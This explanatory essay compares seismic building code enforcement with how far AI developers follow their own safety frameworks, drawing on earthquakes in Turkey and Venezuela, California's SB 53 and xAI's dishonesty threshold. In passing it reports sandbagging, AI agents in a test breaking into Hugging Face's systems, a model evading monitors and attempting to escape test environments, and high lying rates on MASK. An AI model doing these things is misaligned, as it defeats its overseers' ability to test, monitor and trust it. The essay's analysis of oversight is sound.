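# Why published AI safety frameworks may go unimplemented: evidence from seismic building code enforcement

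## How a written rule is meant to reach a building or an AI model

A seismic code is a set of legal rules for designing and constructing buildings to withstand earthquakes. Most earthquake-prone countries have had one for decades. Engineers know how to build an apartment block that stays standing in strong shaking, and the codes require them to do so. Many buildings still fall short of the rules, and often nobody learns which ones until an earthquake happens.

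Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems have published safety frameworks, documents in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks are only about three years old, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work. Building codes have existed for much longer, and earthquakes have repeatedly exposed their failures.

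Different people have to do a series of separate jobs to turn a published rule into a safe building, or a published framework into a safe model. A mistake or shortcut in any one of those jobs can remain in the finished building or model.

A builder follows a code that other people wrote, but an AI developer writes its own framework and, for the most part, also judges whether its model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. Someone checking an AI developer therefore mostly has the developer's own promises to work from, rather than an outside standard like the one a building inspector uses.

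### An apartment block, step by step

Take an eight-storey concrete apartment block with shops on the ground floor, in a city near an active fault.

The first step is a hazard map, which seismologists, usually at a national agency, draw long before anyone buys the land for a building. It shows how hard the ground is likely to shake in each district. A common benchmark is the level of shaking that a site has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years. The map can be wrong for a site near an undiscovered fault or on soft soil that amplifies the shaking.

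A committee of engineers turns the map into a code, and a ministry or legislature gives it legal force. The code sets the sideways forces that the block must resist and how builders must arrange the steel inside its columns. Most codes aim to prevent collapse but accept heavy damage, which is less protection than many residents expect. A week after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, the seismologist Lucy Jones explained in the Los Angeles Times' *If you think the earthquake damage you see in Turkey can’t happen* that under this "life safety" standard, a new building should have less than a 10 percent chance of collapsing in the worst shaking expected.

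Jones's example is Christchurch, New Zealand, where a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2011 shook the city about as hard as its code anticipated. One modern building collapsed, killing 115 people, and the city lost another 1,800 buildings that engineers judged beyond repair. By the standard of the code, this was a success. The number of ruined buildings is therefore poor evidence that anyone broke the rules, and the number of new buildings that collapsed is a much better measure. Jones would prefer a stricter code that keeps buildings repairable, which by most estimates adds about 1 percent to construction costs, but two California bills to require this failed.

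Seismic codes aim to prevent collapse largely by requiring ductility, a structure's ability to bend far past first damage without losing its strength. In a concrete column, ductility comes from closely spaced steel ties, hooked into the core, which hold the concrete together after it cracks.

The owner's structural engineer has to turn these rules into drawings for this block that give the size of every column and the spacing of the ties. Errors at this stage can be ordinary ones, such as the engineer assuming firmer soil than the site has, or the architect making the ground floor far weaker than the floors above it to allow open shopfronts.

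The drawings then go to the municipal building department, or in some countries to a licensed private firm, for plan review. A second engineer checks that the calculations use the right hazard level and that the details match the code. A hurried reviewer may confirm that every sheet is present and stamped without redoing any of the calculations. If the drawings pass, the department issues a permit and work can begin. The permit approves the drawings but doesn't verify the concrete delivered to the site. Some owners build without a permit or add floors that aren't in the drawings.

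Site inspection is meant to confirm that the builder has put the ties in the columns. Before each pour, an inspector should compare the steel with the drawings, measuring the spacing of the ties and checking that their ends hook back into the core. A laboratory crushes sample cylinders of the concrete, usually after 28 days, to measure its strength. Once the crew has poured the concrete, nobody can see the ties without scanning or breaking into the column, so if an inspector misses one visit, a weak column can go undetected for the life of the building. The samples can also mislead if the contractor takes them from a better batch than the one in the walls.

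When construction ends, an official compares the block with the approved plans and issues an occupancy certificate, without which residents cannot legally move in. By then plaster and paint cover the structure, so the official has to trust the earlier inspection records for everything behind them.

Ten years later a shopkeeper on the ground floor removes a column to fit a wider window, and the owner adds a ninth storey. Both changes need a new permit. If nobody applies for one, the block no longer meets the code it met when it opened, and in many cities no routine inspection will detect this.

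### What an AI safety framework contains

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven describe testing that aims to draw out everything a model can do.

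The best-known frameworks differ a good deal in what they cover. The table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents and, for Google DeepMind and xAI, on METR's December 2025 survey.

| Framework | Dangers covered | Halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Will delay in some scenarios, such as when it holds a clear lead over competitors |
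| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At the "Critical" threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Sets conditions |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Sets conditions for halting deployment only |

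Frameworks also differ in how firmly their wording commits a company to act. xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own planned safeguards in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The policy's first version, from 2023, was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed at the time to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

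Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and a separate trust normally receive it afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

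### One AI model, step by step

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI published something at almost every stage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a Critical threshold for cybersecurity sixteen months before anyone needed it. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A lower threshold, High, requires safeguards before release. Critical also requires them during development, but the 2025 text had not yet specified what they should be, and it called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had done so. Like a hazard map, a threshold can miss a danger or put it too high, and words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument about where the threshold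 lies.

The capability evaluation comes next. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and slower work by human experts can follow. OpenAI uses the best tools available and tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal shows little about what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A dangerous model can pass if the testers' tools are poor or if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

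In early August 2026, OpenAI could not establish from its tests that Astra was Critical, but could not rule it out either, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave firmer evidence on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have met the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In work led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

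The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, classifies the model by reading the test results and judging whether it has crossed a threshold. The group later assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Its role is the closest in the chain to plan review, but a city's reviewer can withhold a permit, whereas the group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Outside testers take part when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

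Astra's safeguards had to cover two dangers, a malicious user and the model acting harmfully on its own. The second kind of harm had occurred weeks earlier, when AI agents other than Astra, running one of OpenAI's cyber tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent of the computing power used for the monitored work. The large run restarted on 28 August.

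The 2025 rule had called for a halt until OpenAI had specified standards for the Critical level. Some work on Astra continued throughout, under tighter controls, while OpenAI wrote stricter requirements. The framework gave outsiders no say in whether those measures were enough.

On 1 September OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it released Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI's evidence included a test of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of completing them. The predecessor tried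 to break in in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what score was good enough.

A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, serves some of the same purposes as an occupancy certificate, but the developer issues it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. Six days later, it added a fuller warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September, it revised some health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. These corrections are a good sign about the process, but they came after the release decision that the card was meant to explain.

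The last step is monitoring. Automated classifiers read Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. The apartment block has no real equivalent, since nobody watches its columns from day to day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a significant change to an existing model's use, such as letting customers retrain it, can require new tests, much as adding a storey to a building requires a new permit. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

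A city reviews a building's drawings before anyone pours concrete. An AI developer cannot determine a model's capabilities from a plan, so it has to train the model and then test it, by which time a dangerous model would already exist inside the company. OpenAI has begun to move some of the checking earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on the rules for this at the time.

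### How voluntary frameworks became partly binding

AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

California then gave the promise some legal force. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, set out what a large developer has to do:

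- Publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights, works with third parties and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must update it at least once a year, and must publish any change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played.
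- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.
- Send the same office a regular summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and refrain from retaliating against them.

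Under SB 53, a developer chooses which tests and safeguards to put in its framework, but must then follow them or face a fine. The state can do little about a developer whose rules are weak, as long as its framework covers the topics the law lists. Legislators also removed a clause that would have required outside audits.

Developers also have some control over which of their promises become binding. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document has a top tier for cyberattacks with almost the same definition as Critical, but the instruction to halt development at that level is in the Preparedness Framework. Under the new document, OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds safeguards. OpenAI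 also states that the two documents together describe its practices, so lawyers could dispute how much of the Preparedness Framework the law covers. Anthropic similarly keeps its SB 53 obligations in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

Other governments have taken a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California does and faster incident reports, within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework* described the bill in mid-2026 as recently approved. The European Union's Code of Practice, which the European Commission could begin enforcing in August 2026, commits its signatories to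 having new frontier models evaluated by independent external evaluators, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one.

SB 53 has no equivalent of a building permit, so a developer in California can release a model without official approval. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release. The federal government can also intervene in other ways. According to CSIS, it used an export control directive on 12 June to block non-US citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models.

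## How many earthquake losses come from unenforced codes

Buildings can collapse in an earthquake because builders ignored the code and officials let them, which is what people often blame after a deadly one. They can also collapse because they are older than the code, or because the ground shook harder than the code assumed. Better inspection of new construction can't fix old buildings or make up for a code that requires too little. Before using building codes to predict how AI safety frameworks will fare, it helps to know how much of the damage comes from broken rules.

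### Paso Robles and Bam

Two earthquakes in December 2003 are a common illustration of what enforcement can achieve. On 22 December, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake on the central coast of California killed two people, both in Paso Robles. Four days later, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake in Bam, in south-eastern Iran, killed about 26,000. Both countries had seismic codes and the magnitudes were almost equal, but the gap between the death tolls may not be due to enforcement alone.

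The Bam and Californian earthquakes differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how many losses came from unenforced codes. Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, but the shaking at a building also depends on distance and soil. The fault ran almost directly beneath Bam, whereas the Californian epicentre lay in thinly populated hills about 40 kilometres from Paso Robles. Bam was also several times larger than Paso Robles, and its earthquake came before dawn, when most people were asleep indoors, while the Californian one came late in the morning.

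The houses also differed. Many in Bam had mud-brick walls and heavy roofs, which bury people when they fall. Most Californians live in light timber-framed houses, which rarely kill anyone even when badly damaged. Wealth explains much of this difference. A family that can afford only mud brick cannot meet a code written for steel and concrete, however careful the local inspector is. To isolate the effect of enforcement, a researcher would need to compare towns with similar shaking, materials and incomes but different inspection, which isn't possible with a single pair of earthquakes.

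Even the two deaths in California had little to do with anyone ignoring a code. They happened at an unreinforced brick building from 1892. The city required owners to strengthen such buildings, but the deadline was still years away.

### Three causes of collapse

A building that fails in an earthquake may predate the modern code. It may have met every rule in force when it opened, and only strengthening or replacing it would have made it safer. Another building may have violated the code in force when it was built, in which case a competent inspector could have caught the fault. A third may have followed the code but faced stronger shaking than the code required it to withstand, in which case only a stricter code or a better hazard map would have helped.

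A hypothetical city of 1,000 buildings shows how much the mix of old and new matters. Suppose 600 are old and 400 are new, and one in five of the new ones violates the code.

| Buildings | Number | Chance of collapse | Collapses | Collapses if all new buildings complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 600 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| New, breaking the code | 80 | 8% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| New, complying | 320 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
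| Total | 1,000 | | 68 | 62 |

Perfect enforcement of the new code would prevent 6 of the 68 collapses, or about 9 percent. But it would prevent 6 of the 8 collapses among new buildings, where a building that breaks the code is 16 times as likely to collapse as one that complies. An engineer who surveys only new buildings would therefore correctly conclude that enforcement is their main problem, while an official who counts every collapse in the city would correctly conclude that the main problem is old buildings.

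Enforcement also matters more as a city replaces its old buildings. If only 200 of the 1,000 buildings were old and the rates stayed the same, 36 buildings would collapse, and perfect enforcement would prevent 12 of those collapses, or a third.

### Building ages in the 2023 Turkish earthquakes

The best-known figures come from southern Turkey, where two earthquakes with magnitudes of about 7.8 and 7.6 struck near Kahramanmaraş on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 50,000 people. Teams from Middle East Technical University inspected sites in five provinces, and *Performance of RC buildings after Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes* (Binici, Yakut and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 97 percent of the collapsed buildings dated from before 2000. More than 5,000 newer buildings also collapsed or needed urgent demolition.

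*After the earthquakes* (Turner, 2024) applies the 97 percent figure to buildings in Kahramanmaraş that predate a 1997 code update, but the study's cutoff is 2000. The figure also seems to cover more than that one province. The news site Hispanatolia reported the same percentage from a group of Turkish academics, for more than 160,000 buildings that the earthquakes destroyed or left needing demolition across eleven provinces. Three percent of 160,000 is 4,800, which is close to the study's count of newer buildings.

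In 2021, nearly half of Turkish households lived in buildings completed after 2000, so newer buildings were not rare enough to explain so small a share. The figure is national and counts households instead of buildings, so it can't give a collapse rate for the earthquake zone, but newer buildings clearly did much better than older ones.

If these counts are right, perfect enforcement of the rules after 2000 could have saved at most about 3 percent of the lost buildings. The share of lives saved could be higher, because a large modern apartment block holds many more people than an old house.

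Enforcement may still have mattered substantially. Turkey adopted a much better code in 1998 and changed its construction law after the 1999 earthquake near Istanbul, partly by bringing in private inspection firms. Binici and colleagues treat a building's age as a sign of compliance with both modern codes and modern inspection. A building from 1990 usually had neither, so we can't tell from its collapse which of the two would have saved it.

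Many of the old buildings also violated the codes of their own day. *Investigation of RC Buildings after 6 February 2023, Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye Earthquakes* reports that most of the collapsed or badly damaged buildings dated from 1975 to 2000, when site inspections were rare or non-existent, and that their design and construction did not fully comply with the codes then in force. Those codes were weaker than today's, but Turner notes that the 1975 version already mentioned ductility.

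This changes the result for the invented city. Suppose that half of its 600 old buildings broke the code of their time and collapse at a rate of 15 percent, while the other half complied and collapse at 5 percent. The old buildings still produce 60 collapses, 45 from the first half and 15 from the second, but enforcing the old code when it applied would have prevented 30 of them. Adding the 6 preventable collapses among new buildings makes 36 of 68 preventable, or just over half, instead of 9 percent. Nobody has measured the real split in Turkey, so the building-age data are compatible with a large role for enforcement if one counts failures to enforce codes decades ago.

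#### Why newer buildings fell

Field surveys of the newer buildings found both bad design and bad construction. *2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Doublet* (Öncü, Varolgüneş and colleagues, 2026) compared damage in eleven cities. The defects in older buildings were mostly weak concrete, poorly arranged steel and open ground floors. Newer buildings more often had too few or misplaced shear walls, the solid concrete walls that resist sideways forces. Some newer buildings also differed from their drawings, which the researchers linked to poor workmanship and poor site supervision. In Hatay province, the engineers Sahin and Elghazouli also found poor materials and alterations that were not in the plans.

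These surveys describe typical faults and don't count them. Öncü and colleagues picked representative cases and did no material testing, so their work doesn't show how many of the 5,000 or so newer buildings fell because someone broke the code. They describe at least one building they photographed, in Adıyaman, as code-compliant, though it collapsed at its open ground floor. Turner gives a similar account of the Rönesans Rezidans, a large residential building from 2011 whose collapse was widely reported. Its construction probably followed the regulations, but its architectural design made it vulnerable. Mustafa Erdik, an earthquake engineer in Istanbul, told Turner that any engineering graduate in Turkey can sign off any project. In such a case, the weakness is in the rules about who may design a building, and an inspector comparing the block with its approved drawings might have found nothing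 wrong.

#### How hard the ground shook

For ordinary buildings, Turkey's code uses a common benchmark, the level of shaking with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or once in 475 years on average. Buildings taller than 70 metres must also not collapse in rarer shaking, with a 2 percent chance in 50 years, or once in 2,475 years. *Turkish earthquake death tolls* (Woo, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison by Alpyüryür and Ulutas of both levels with recordings from two badly hit places, Antakya and Pazarcık. The shaking exceeded the 475-year level for buildings of most heights. It exceeded even the 2,475-year level for buildings that sway back and forth in less than half a second, which as a rule of thumb have up to about five storeys.

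Before 2023, seismologists had records of earthquakes on individual segments of this fault, and one study had estimated a maximum magnitude of 7.3 for the Pazarcık segment. In 2023 several segments ruptured together. According to Woo and colleagues, no hazard model had included that combination, so even engineers who followed the code perfectly were designing for too small an earthquake.

A ductile building can survive shaking above its design level because it has strength in reserve. *Structural damages during the February 06, 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes in Turkey* reports that some buildings designed to the 2018 code collapsed or suffered heavy damage under loads greater than the code required. Most new buildings designed and built to be ductile survived and protected the people inside, though many were badly damaged. Strong shaking and poor construction can therefore together bring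 down a building that would have survived either alone. Woo and colleagues blame both for the death toll, and add that earthquake loss models had widely underestimated how many buildings violated the code.

### The Venezuelan housing towers of 2026

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the coast of Venezuela about 40 seconds apart and killed more than 6,500 people. In the seaside town of Caraballeda, 15 public housing towers collapsed, each with at least 240 flats. The government had built them for families who lost their homes in the floods and landslides of 2010, as part of President Hugo Chávez's plan to build three million homes. The towers were too new for age to explain their collapse, so they look like a clear case of a code violation.

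The main evidence for that is *CNN investigation uncovers construction flaws in public housing towers that collapsed* (Schmitz, Hernández and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The reporters studied photographs and video from the construction sites and footage of the collapses, and asked engineers to assess them. *Venezuela'daki Depremlerde Çöken Kamu Konutlarında İnşaat Hataları Ortaya Çıktı* (Kalaycı, 2026) recounts that images from five complexes show steel ties with ends bent at 90 degrees, which broke the building rules. Modern seismic codes generally require a sharper bend of about 135 degrees, so that the end hooks back into the core of the column. With a 90-degree bend, the end sits in the outer layer of concrete, and once shaking breaks that layer off, the tie can open and the core can burst. In three complexes the steel was also deeply rusted, which the engineers said may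 be a sign of poor concrete.

The way the government built the towers makes carelessness plausible. A presidential office oversaw the work, and contractors finished the complexes in less than a year with crews working two or three shifts a day, according to Kommersant's *CNN* (2026). Many contractors won their contracts without competition. CNN also calculated from satellite images that 63 percent of the programme's high-rises in Caraballeda had collapsed.

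But the investigation does not prove that the flaws brought the towers down. The engineers said only that the flaws could have made the towers more vulnerable, although Kommersant's headline says the housing collapsed because of defects. The photographs show only the ties that were visible that day, and nobody has published a comparison with the ties in towers that survived. Kalaycı seems to count OPPPE 25, a complex with the same 90-degree bends, among those still standing. If so, the bends alone cannot explain which towers fell.

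Photographs of ties can also fail to show the fault that caused a collapse. *Small Details, Big Consequences*, a field note by the engineering firm Miyamoto International, describes another collapsed building in Venezuela that had good hooks, good spacing and enough steel. It collapsed because the bars did not continue into the foundation.

The shaking in Venezuela may have been too strong for almost any building. The government had let its local seismic instruments stop working, so Eduardo Miranda, a civil engineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues reconstructed the ground motion frame by frame from two security cameras. The footage shows eight buildings collapsing at once, in less than a second. Garcia Cano and Burke (2026), in *Takeaways from AP investigation into collapse of housing towers during Venezuela's earthquakes*, report that the reconstructed motion is among the largest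 ever documented. Miranda told them that even buildings meeting Japan's standards would have had difficulty withstanding it.

The site added to the danger, and even perfect ties would not have removed that risk. Scientists had warned the government not to build on that strip of coast, which lies close to a major fault and has silty soil that amplifies shaking, according to Radio América's *Investigación de AP* (2026). Buildings of 10 to 20 storeys can also sway at the same frequency as the seismic waves, which makes each swing larger.

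Venezuela's inspectors have found a mixture of causes. In September, Francisco Garcés, who heads the official commission, said that some of the failed buildings showed "inadequate practices" and that others had failed despite adequate construction (Solórzano, 2026, *Ministro Garcés afirma que encontraron "prácticas inadecuadas" en construcciones*). He did not say how many fell into each group. In November, the commission was still inspecting damage, including columns that had lost their concrete cover and steel bars that had become thinner (Palacios, 2026, *Comisión Presidencial inicia II fase de inspección en Macuto Mar*).

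Old buildings account for much of the damage elsewhere in the country. The volunteer project SismoAyuda had collected reports on 2,366 buildings by 12 July. Among the damaged buildings of known age, 332 dated from before 1970, more than from all later years combined, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What We Know About Material Damage After the Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026). People chose which buildings to report, so the sample may not be representative.

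Drawings, soil studies and inspection records could show whether the contractors followed the code, but Garcia Cano and Burke found that the government had published none of them. Crews are dynamiting damaged buildings, which may destroy some physical evidence. For now, the photographs are good evidence that someone broke the code in at least five complexes. It remains unknown how many of the 15 towers would have stood if everyone had followed it.

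### Sorting AI failures by cause

When an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, critics may similarly assume that the developer broke its safety framework. The harm could instead come from a framework that asked for too little, or from a system that was in use before the relevant rule existed. Each needs a different remedy:

- With a weak rule, the developer does everything its framework requires, and the harm happens anyway. The threshold may be too high, or the framework may not cover the danger at all, as the Turkish hazard models did not cover several fault segments rupturing together. Outside inspectors would report full compliance, and only a better framework would help.
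- With a broken rule, the framework requires a test or safeguard and the developer skips it or does it badly. Inspection and penalties can help here.
- A system older than the rule may have met every requirement on the day of its release. The developer can add safeguards to a model that it runs on its own computers. If it has published the model's weights, other people hold copies that it cannot recall or change.

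To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which version of the framework applied when the developer made the decision. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's first policy, for example, contained a firmer promise to pause than its current one. Judging a 2024 decision by a 2026 framework would be like calling a Turkish block from 1990 illegal because it doesn't meet the 2018 code. It would also be wrong to excuse the block because of its age if it broke the 1975 code, which was in force when it was built.

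California's SB 53 mainly addresses rule-breaking, since it penalises large developers for departing from frameworks they write themselves. Its requirement to publish a risk report applies to new frontier models, so a model from 2025 can stay in use without one.

Weak rules probably account for a larger share of the problem in AI than in construction, because a developer that writes its own framework can leave out an expensive safeguard and fully comply with the rest. Old AI systems may matter less than old buildings, because companies replace their leading models within months or a few years, while an apartment block can stand for half a century. Models with published weights are an exception, because people can keep using them indefinitely.

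Nobody can yet fill in an AI version of the table above. Engineers can count collapsed buildings and look up when each was built, but serious AI incidents are few, and outsiders often can't see what a company required of its staff at the time. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents running one of OpenAI's tests is an example. If OpenAI's rules required stricter isolation for those agents and its staff neglected it, enforcement failed. If the rules didn't require it, an inspector that week could have found every safeguard in the framework in place.

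## How far AI developers have followed their own frameworks

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify because outsiders know little about the rules OpenAI had in force that week. For other decisions the rule is public, and where the outcome is public too, comparing them gives a first idea of how often developers do what their frameworks require.

How closely a company follows its safety framework is a separate question from how good the framework is. Most published scorecards grade the frameworks themselves, or what companies disclose about their work, so a high grade doesn't mean that a company kept its promises.

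### How good the frameworks are on paper

Researchers have scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

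These scores are low partly because the frameworks are being compared with the methods of nuclear operators, who have had decades to develop them. But companies could improve a lot without new ideas, since one that adopted the best practices already present across the twelve documents would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The researchers also found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is almost impossible to break, so a company with a poor framework may have a clean compliance record.

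In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. One group of indicators covers the content of safety frameworks. Another covers risk assessment, for which the experts considered the tests companies had carried out, not their stated intentions.

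| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Every company's grades for its framework and its risk assessment are less than one full letter apart. Companies with better documents also seem to do more testing, which is mild evidence that the documents reflect real work. But the same experts gave both grades, and their impression of one may have influenced the other. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no frameworks but avoided an F in that category, mainly because of the Chinese regulations they work under.

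The experts criticize the leading companies more for how they enforce their frameworks than for what the frameworks cover. Even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The experts found no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

### Two sets of earlier promises

The most systematic study of whether companies kept their word covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each, up to the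 end of 2024.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored just over 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

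Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but only 17 percent matches its counts.) Eleven companies scored zero. Some of them, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mostly build products on other companies' models and may have few weights of their own to protect.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done the work without announcing it. Only one of the commitments required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep quiet about security. But the scoring was generous in other respects. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. So the 53 percent figure could understate or overstate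 what companies did.

The promise companies made in Seoul is much easier to check, because it required them to publish a document. By METR's December 2025 count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Mistral and Z.ai were among the other eight, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

No one has done a comparable study of whether developers kept the promises in their frameworks. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which became known because a critic complained.

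### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest breach involves xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025), which made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. The tester asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then asks again in a setting that encourages a lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

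Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new programming model. (xAI calls its system cards model cards.) xAI did not mention its 50 percent limit. It wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It also considered the model low-risk overall, partly because its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time.

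A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the limit had no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use. That is correct, and xAI's own model card weakens the excuse. The company wrote there that it had run most of its usual tests because people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them.

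xAI had not answered the blog post a week after it first appeared. It could have argued that its framework only describes thresholds that it "may utilize", which might make the entire document optional. But the sentence that sets the limit contains no "may".

xAI's limit would have offered little protection even if the company had followed it, and breaking it doesn't show that the model was dangerous. According to the blog, MASK is a poor guide to whether a model would pursue harmful goals of its own, since a model could notice the test and behave well. The limit was also lenient. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could pass while giving few honest answers. An older model, Grok 2, lied on 63 percent of questions, answered honestly on 14 percent and mostly dodged the rest.

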